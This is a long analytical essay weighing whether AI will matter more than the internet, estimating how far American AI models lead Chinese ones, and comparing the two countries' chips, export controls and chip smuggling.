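The argument that AI will matter more than the internet has four premises. AI can do most mental work, or soon will. Copies of a capable system are cheap. Large numbers of copies will speed up research, including research on AI. Companies, hospitals and governments will use these systems and the research they produce. AI would then increase the supply of mental work, whereas the internet carried the products of that work to more people. If all four premises hold, it is hard to see how AI could matter less than the internet.

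The mathematics supports the premise about mental work, but proofs are unusually easy to check. A model can check its attempts in Lean and discard those that fail, while a lawyer or a headteacher has no such checker. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they first tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

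People also still choose the problems. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) makes this point and adds that people supply the initial strategies. However, people did not supply the initial strategy for the 3-SAT result. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, urges mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to their field instead of only asking what will happen to it.

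The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, replies that nobody has explained why AI could not do any particular thing a person does. If a model is bad at some task, a company can pay people to record themselves doing it, then train the next model on the recordings. This is a good reason to doubt that any mental task is permanently out of reach, but it doesn't show how long the hard ones will take. Even if they take a while, AI could come to matter more than the internet while still failing at a fair number of jobs.

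The premise about cheap copies starts from the fact that a developer can train a model once and then run as many copies as its chips allow, while educating one mathematician takes over twenty years. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model solved ten open problems using tokens that would cost roughly $2,000 at the company's prices, or about $200 per problem. In an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician told Claude to "take a real stab" at it. None of Claude's first 650 ideas worked. In a second session, about 60 copies worked for a day and a half and reviewed one another's results. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they found a new lower bound.

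But the $2,000 for ten problems leaves out the cost of training the model and the time people spent turning its arguments into manuscripts. Cheap answers can also add up to a large bill. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August. Over 250 working days that would be $150,000, about as much as a good salary. OpenAI presumably pays this because it thinks the work is worth more. The spending suggests that AI labour is productive and that chips and electricity will limit how much of it the world can use at once.

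AI could surpass the internet by the widest margin if it speeds up research. AI can help build better AI, whereas a faster internet connection does not design the next one. If the improved system is also better at research, the process can repeat, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted in February that the effective workforce of each leading American lab would grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems.

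Thinking is only one part of research, however. Suppose a new drug takes two years to discover and eight years to test. An AI that made discovery instant would cut the total from ten years to eight. Kapoor and colleagues accept that trials are a bottleneck for medicine, but they ask whether computer simulation could replace some testing and whether regulators could work differently. AI research has fewer delays of this kind because its experiments run on computers, although the largest still need scarce chips. A rapid speedup from AI is therefore more plausible in AI research than in medicine.

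### "AI as normal technology"

The most influential objection to the premise about adoption comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They separate progress in AI methods from the development of applications and from adoption. For example, a laboratory might take only months to build a model that can read medical scans. A company then has to turn it into a product that regulators will approve, and a hospital has to buy the product, train its staff and decide who answers for mistakes. Better methods do little to shorten those later stages, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy.

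The essay counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor, although readers often take it that way. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that the word does not mean mundane or predictable either. In July, Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that AI was a transformative technology "on the scale of the industrial revolution" (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). Trump did not make so strong a claim until November. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore disagree with people who expect the change within a few years, but their view is compatible with AI becoming far bigger than the internet.

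Their position has also shifted somewhat. The 2025 essay rejected scenarios of very rapid takeoff and called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". In July 2026 Narayanan said that the framework was correct "unless and until" something broke the pattern, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He still thought that no achievement inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation whose work will include regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended AI research, to give early warning. They still claim that people and organisations will set the pace, but they now watch for self-improvement.

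Recent evidence on how readily people adopt AI is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues cite public resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. Even in mathematics, some researchers still avoid AI. *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) reports that the term "AI vegans" came up at a discussion among mathematicians hosted by MIT. But less than six weeks after OpenAI announced its 3-SAT result, researchers were running a survey on how FOCS, one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, should change. Scott Aaronson advertised the survey when he published Braverman's essay on his blog.

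Companies may also need to reorganise less for AI than they did for electric motors, because an AI agent can often use the same software and documents as the employee it assists. That should make the first gains quicker. The objection still seems sound in one respect, which is that larger gains would require companies to change who does what.

### Acemoglu's calculation

In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, produced the best-known low estimate of AI's economic effect. The published version, *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), treats the economy as a long list of tasks. It then applies Hulten's theorem, according to which the gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy's costs that a technology affects, multiplied by the average saving on that share.

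He began with estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value. Using AI would be profitable for only about 23% of those within ten years, which reduced the share to 4.6%. Early experiments suggested that AI cut labour costs by about 27% on the tasks it helped with. Labour is only part of the cost of a task, so the saving on the whole cost was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

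For a business that spends $1,000, this means $46 goes on tasks AI can profitably help with, and AI saves $6.62 of it. Across the economy, total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the labour and equipment used to produce it, rises by 0.66% over the decade. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the early experiments had used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He put the gain in GDP at about 1%, including the effect of the extra investment that higher productivity would bring, according to an article from MIT's Sloan business school. The same article cites Goldman Sachs's forecast of a 7% gain in global GDP over ten years.

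The formula makes it easy to see how much depends on the inputs:

| Share of tasks affected | Average cost saving | Productivity gain over ten years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% (Acemoglu) | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
| 20% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 14.4% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2.3% |

Information technology added about two-thirds of a percentage point a year to growth in output per hour in the late 1990s. To match that for a decade, AI would have to cut the cost of about half of all tasks by 14.4%, or of a fifth of them by 35%. The comparison is rough because output per hour includes gains from giving workers more equipment, while total factor productivity excludes them. The bottom row is even rougher because Hulten's theorem works well only for small changes.

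The task share in the top row already looks low. American workers used generative AI during 5.3% of their working hours in August 2026, a little over two years after Acemoglu's paper came out. Hours of use are not the same as tasks on which AI saves money, but it would be surprising if the share of such tasks stayed below 5% until 2034. The savings figure came from experiments with models that are now several generations old.

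Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) uses Acemoglu's framework with newer evidence and counts more occupations as affected. It estimates that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. That is more than double Acemoglu's figure for productivity, but far below what information technology achieved. The estimate dates from September 2025, so it too predates the models that produced that autumn's mathematical results.

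Even with better inputs, Acemoglu's formula would measure savings only on tasks that people already do, which is the method's main gap. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, the earlier working paper, states as a condition that AI's effects come through cost savings and productivity improvements on individual tasks. The formula therefore leaves out new kinds of drugs and better ways of designing chips. A critical essay, *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, objects that Acemoglu dismisses faster research in a single sentence, although it may be the most important channel. According to the essay, even a mild change, in which more fields made advances by using large amounts of computing power, could double productivity growth.

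The same formula would have missed much of the internet's value. In 1995 an economist could have estimated the savings from replacing letters with email and paper catalogues with web pages, but running a search engine or a video site would not have been on the list of existing tasks. Acemoglu's 0.66% is best read as an estimate of what AI would add if it only made existing work cheaper and the models stayed close to those of 2023.

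### Forecasts of general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do the full range of mental work that people can. In October 2026 the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. On 25 November Digg reported that his co-founder Shane Legg had provisionally estimated a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", a lower bar, before 2028. Both men have spent their careers building AI and work for a company that sells it, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism.

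Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In "The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development", published on 13 November, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was the speed of progress in mathematics. That progress is fair evidence for fields where a computer can check the answer, but Patel's forecast covers every field, and Kapoor and colleagues' rejected papers count against extending the evidence to the others so quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, wrote on 19 November that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continued, but added that they might not.

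The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040, meaning he thought it equally likely to come before or after that year.

Erdil's forecast is more useful than the optimistic ones for comparing AI with the internet. In 2040 generative AI will be about as old as the internet was in 2013, when people had smartphones, online shops and social networks but still did nearly all their work themselves. An economy that machines could run without human labour would be a much bigger change. Even if Erdil's forecast is a decade too early, AI would very probably come to matter more than the internet. It would fail to do so only if it stalled near its present abilities, or if organisations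 left most of those abilities unused for a generation. Both are possible, but the first looks unlikely after the autumn of 2026, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who have thought carefully about the second, still expect a transformation.

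## How far American AI models are ahead of Chinese ones

Trump ties his claim that the United States leads China "by a lot" to data centres and power plants, but most researchers who track the two countries compare their best models. American models were ahead in February 2026 and still are. Estimates of their lead range from a couple of weeks to nine months, partly because people measure different things.

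One country's lead over another in AI can be measured in test scores or in time. A difference in current scores on the same test is easy to check but hard to interpret, since 58 points against 46 could represent a month's work or two years'. A lead in time is the number of months the second country takes to reach a level of capability after the first has reached it. Both comparisons usually cover only the models that customers can use. Laboratories also withhold some models, sometimes permanently, so comparing everything they have built might show a different gap.

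### Turning scores into months

Suppose an American model first scores 60 on a test in March, and no Chinese model does so until September. The American lead at that score is six months, even if the best American score has risen to 75 by then.

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score per model. For any given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and counts back to the last time the best American score was no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Between 2023 and about the end of 2025, every frontier model was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap never fell below four months, and it reached 14 in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat OpenAI's GPT-4.

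At the end of 2025, five weeks before Trump's interview, the top Chinese models scored about 145. No Chinese model had passed the 146.8 scored by o3, which OpenAI had released on 16 April 2025. By Epoch's rule, the American lead was then about eight and a half months.

That figure is less exact than it looks. Epoch AI scores DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the best Chinese models of the time, at 144.6, with a plausible range from 141 to 147. Epoch estimates that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, so an error of three points in the model's score would move the estimate by about two and a half months.

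The estimate also depends heavily on the date. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until the country behind releases something better, and then it drops suddenly. It dropped in 2026, and Epoch AI found that from January to May the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the American ones closed, so this is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the countries. Four to nine months is therefore a fair estimate of the gap on the day Trump spoke to Llamas.

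### Two months or eight for the same model

In April 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a new model from a Chinese company known for strong, cheap open-weight models. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the leading American models.

CAISI borrowed its method from school examinations. A pupil who answers hard questions correctly is probably abler than one who answers only easy ones, and a question that only able pupils answer is probably hard. CAISI treated 35 models as the pupils and the tasks in 16 benchmarks (standard tests for AI) as the questions. It assumed that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

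*p* = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>)

and then found the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

On the resulting scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should have succeeded about 93% of the time.

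The gap varied greatly by subject. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96% or 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved between 96% and 100%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On difficult hacking challenges, they scored 32% and 71%.

DeepSeek's own tests, by contrast, put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to calculate a gap of 2.2 months for the same model, the smallest on record.

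CAISI may have a political motive for finding a large gap. Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models, according to NIST, its parent agency. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda" and that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's showed a widening one. But CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

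Independent evidence also suggests that the choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on public tests, but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on a public test's questions, sometimes by accident, because people copy them around the web. Private tests may also cover different skills, so this need not explain the whole difference. Still, a Chinese model's score on a private test is probably the better guide to how it will handle unfamiliar work.

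### The leading models at the end of 2026

The strongest Chinese challenge came from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up that released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the new model solved 65.7% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that K3.1 Pro cost half as much as Opus 5.5 and that no open-weight model had come so close to the frontier on the Artificial Analysis index.

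Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or upgraded several tests in its index, and 60% of the new index came from tests with private questions or answers.

| Model | Company | Old index, 23 October | New index, 27 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google (US) | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 55 | 46 |

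Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of both GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on the Friday and behind both on the Tuesday, although the model had not changed. Its gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The private questions may have caused some of this, but Artificial Analysis also added harder scientific and coding tasks at the same time, so it is difficult to say how much.

The Chinese technology group Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November. Bloomberg reported that the company claimed performance rivalling Anthropic and OpenAI, and that it did not release the weights. The claim gains some credibility from an earlier Alibaba model, Qwen3.8-Max, which in August took first place in the Artificial Analysis ranking for agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). It scored 55.4 and beat the leading Claude and GPT models of the time, according to 华尔街见闻's *Artificial Analysis榜单：阿里Qwen3.8Agentic能力得分全球第一*,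 a Chinese financial news report.

The most recent estimate of the lead in time is from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), dated 3 December. It used another Artificial Analysis scale, designed to compare models across years. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337, a level Anthropic's earlier Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before.

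The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Raschka also counts Kimi from the day its weights were published, although customers could use the model through Moonshot's service from 23 October. Counting from that earlier date, a Chinese company took 52 days to reach the level of Fable 5.1.

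Raschka's 93-day figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, so it excludes closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max. If Qwen4-Max is as good as Alibaba claims, the gap between the countries is smaller than 93 days. The gap may well be larger on private tests. Three months is a reasonable central estimate for released models in December, but five or six would not be surprising.

### What a few months are worth

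A three-month lead matters more the faster AI models are improving. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes skilled people. In "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026), METR found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

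If Chinese models follow the same path *n* months later, the American models' tasks are 2<sup>*n*/3.6</sup> times as long as the Chinese models'. A six-month lag makes them about 3.2 times as long.

| American lead in time | American tasks are longer by a factor of | Length of Chinese task when the American one is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.5 | 18 hours |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 15 hours |
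| 6 months | 3.2 | 8.5 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 6 hours |

With a six-month lead, the American model can finish tasks that would take a skilled person more than three eight-hour days, while the Chinese model can finish tasks that would take about one. If task lengths doubled only every seven months, the same lead would make the American tasks just 1.8 times as long as the Chinese ones. A country can therefore stay six months behind for years while the difference in ability widens.

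Progress seems to have sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the previous two. The four-month lag in early 2026 corresponded to a gap of 8 points. At the earlier pace, the best models would have taken nearly seven months to improve that much.

However, METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and the calculation assumes that Chinese models improve along the same curve. The ability to do longer tasks also matters much more to some users than to others, since someone who wants help with a letter gains nothing from a model that can work alone for 27 hours instead of 15.

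### Copying a rival's outputs

American officials and companies accuse Chinese laboratories of keeping up by distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

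佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng, writes that the accusations grew in the autumn. Three American security agencies, including the FBI, took up the matter, Anthropic complained again, and OpenAI published its first report on its efforts against distillation. After Anthropic strengthened its defences, Chinese companies released no flagship model for more than two months, which many people took as a confession.

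Moonshot denied the charge and said that Kimi K3's improvement came mainly from its own original design. 佘 adds that K3.1 Pro improved even with the new defences in place, and calls this the most direct counterexample to the theory that Chinese models depend entirely on copying. The improvement does count against the strongest version of that theory, though copying can still get past defences. But K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with a lot of further training, so its success is poor evidence about how Moonshot built K3.

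How much Chinese laboratories learn from American models affects what the gap means more than its size. A customer who runs Kimi does not care where its abilities came from. But a laboratory that learns mostly from a rival's answers will struggle to overtake that rival, and would slow down if the rival stopped selling access. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates the abilities China develops with its own chips, people and data from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. Its preferred question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. If much of China's progress is borrowed, Chinese companies would slow down too.

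Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects the gap to grow to as much as nine months because of American export controls and the crackdown on distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro had already appeared by then, so Ahmed is predicting that the recovery will not last.

### Models that nobody outside can test

All these estimates depend on release dates. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and some do have strong private models. The Claude model that found the core of the new 3-SAT method in October and the OpenAI model that solved ten open problems were both internal.

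In April 2026 Anthropic had limited another powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations. Whether it is counted affects the lowest estimates of the gap. One commenter in a forum thread, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, put the gap at under two months "when you don't count Mythos", noting that Kimi K2.6, from April, narrowly beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, on the Artificial Analysis index. Another commenter argued that the best internal model is the one that counts if AI is going to speed up AI research, since a laboratory can use it for research without selling it.

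Chinese laboratories presumably have unreleased models too. Without dates and scores for either side's unreleased models, nobody can say whether the gap between them is larger than the gap between released models, or by how much. It is more likely to be larger than smaller, because the known examples of exceptional unreleased models are American.

### Coding, hacking and everyday use

Kimi K3's launch showed how much the gap depends on the kind of work. On Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, Kimi K3 ranked first for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it also tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the general text ranking. By this measure, American models had almost no lead in everyday use.

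A week later, Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI published a joint test of Kimi K3's hacking ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs programs inside Google's Chrome browser and asked for working attacks. Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it six and seven times.

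The testers called these results preliminary. They had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same help. Other evidence suggests the gap in hacking is shrinking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, reports the British institute's finding that two leading Chinese models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025.

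Moonshot deliberately limited K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). This may make future hacking tests harder to interpret, because a low score could reflect those limits as well as gaps in Moonshot's technical ability.

### Whether this is "a lot"

Many people who think the lead is small rely on scores. According to Caixin Global (2026), Stanford University's AI Index 2026 concluded in April that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed, though it counted 50 American models and 30 Chinese ones. Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October the gap was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026)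 in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper.

Percentages like these can make two models look more alike than they are, because both can score near 100% on an easy test even if one is much better at harder work. On one of CAISI's mathematics competitions, GPT-5.5 solved 99% of the problems and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 96%, which means DeepSeek's model failed four times as often.

Kimi K3 convinced some observers that the American lead in time had gone as well. Axios wrote in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) that the model had "all but erased" the lead. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" that K3 had overturned the conventional view that China lagged by six to eight months.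 The Flanders-China headline put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

Raschka later calculated that Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, which is far more than a couple of weeks. K3's results on the tests Moonshot published were also weaker than the excitement implied. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts only 12 of those 35 tests on which K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz argued that the model did better on benchmarks than it would in practice, and noted that its preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. That would make K3 about as good as one should have expected from a Chinese company in July 2026.

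Trump was right in February that American models were ahead, and "by a lot" was a defensible description of a four-to-nine-month lead in such a fast-moving field. The phrase is harder to defend for December, with a gap of about three months in released models. One good Chinese release could close most of that gap, and many customers would not notice it. It is still a large advantage for anyone who needs an AI to work alone for days or to break into a well-defended network, and the gap is probably larger when unreleased models are included.

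Contrary to the claim, China is ahead of the United States in open-weight models, which anyone can download. Raschka puts the lead at about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 on Raschka's scale when its weights came out on 1 December, against 337 for China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

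## Chips, electricity and the use of AI in the two countries

The largest American advantage over China in AI is in computer chips. When Trump explains why the United States leads, he talks mostly about power plants, but China generates far more electricity than the United States. China is ahead in some uses of AI and behind in others.

### Shares of the world's AI compute

Researchers often measure compute in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and a newer chip with four times its computing power counts as four. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the world's capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

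About 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which uses customs records and production data. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, for large computer clusters in May 2025, gave the United States about three-quarters and China 15%. By these estimates, the United States has five to seven times as much AI compute as China.

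The gap is wider when compute is counted by owner. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while five American companies owned more than 70%. Google alone owned about a quarter. But the Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by then, roughly a third of the country's total. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

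Both figures also leave out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of the compute that China uses, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). China therefore has access to more compute than the ownership figures imply, but still far less than the United States.

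Individual sites differ even more. Huawei, which designs China's leading AI chips, runs a data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Huawei against Nvidia

Huawei's chips are less powerful than Nvidia's and it can get fewer of them made, so its total output of compute is lower.

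| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second, best chip in volume production (low-precision, in quadrillions) | 2 | 13.5 |
| AI chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total compute (H100-equivalents) | 880,000 | 23 million |

Nvidia ships about four times as many chips as Huawei, and they are nearly seven times as powerful on average, so their total computing power is about 26 times that of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI, which made these estimates, thinks the gap is probably wider in practice because Nvidia's software makes better use of the hardware.

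Memory is currently Huawei's main constraint. An AI chip needs a constant supply of data, which comes from stacks of very fast memory beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese factories will supply enough of this high-bandwidth memory for only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year. Huawei is fitting half of the chips with slower memory and most of the rest with foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. If it used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

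Huawei's chips also have about half as many transistors per square millimetre as Nvidia's, because American controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. One of its systems joins 384, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But larger systems need more chips, and Huawei doesn't have enough of them. Huawei also sells its chips more cheaply, which cuts Nvidia's advantage per dollar to about 3.4 times.

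Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the AI chips in the world's data centres, so the American lead in compute depends on factories that China could blockade. Epoch AI nevertheless estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply.

### How American export controls work

Since 2022 the United States has required companies to get a licence before sending certain advanced chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sets performance limits and decides on applications. A company can apply to sell a chip above the limits or design one that falls below them. The controls apply to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan because Nvidia designs them with American technology. Separate rules cover chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, which is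 why Huawei cannot simply replace the restricted chips with its own.

Nvidia designed the H20 for China to meet these limits. The Trump administration stopped its sale in April 2025 and allowed it again three months later, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In August the government agreed to take 15% of the revenue from these sales.

In December 2025 Trump went further, saying Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. BIS issued a rule in January 2026 allowing case-by-case approval, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained, in line with Trump's earlier statement to O'Donnell that the most advanced chips would put China level with the United States.

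By May 2026, BIS had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to House records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). An H200 has about the same raw computing power as an H100, so those licences covered roughly as much compute as Huawei will produce all year. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster.

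Very few of the chips arrived. The records marked the licences "Approved, not shipped", and in July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports. Much of the resistance came from Beijing. In August the Chinese government let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s, but required each to keep most of its allowance outside mainland China, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Grunewald estimated in November that about 40,000 had entered the mainland, fewer than one in twenty of those approved.

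Sales then grew briefly before stopping. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its latest quarter, Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping them. It gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned, partly over an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a customer under investigation for smuggling chips into China. He returned after 11 days at Trump's urging and still argues for selling to China.

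### Smuggled and rented chips

Megaspeed, based in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company and could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Most of its known business was renting chips in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, which was generally legal.

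Trade statistics give broader evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that China recorded 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan recorded sending there. Much of that gap can be explained without smuggling, because China records where a server was made, Taiwan records where it goes next, and many ordinary servers pass through third countries. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

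On 15 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the controls on chip shipments, according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A data centre abroad now needs a licence to use advanced American chips if it supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China. Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there, according to a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

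The rule took effect on 19 November, so nobody knows yet how well it works. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data centre revenue next year. If that is even roughly right, rented chips mattered far more to Chinese companies than the H200 licences did.

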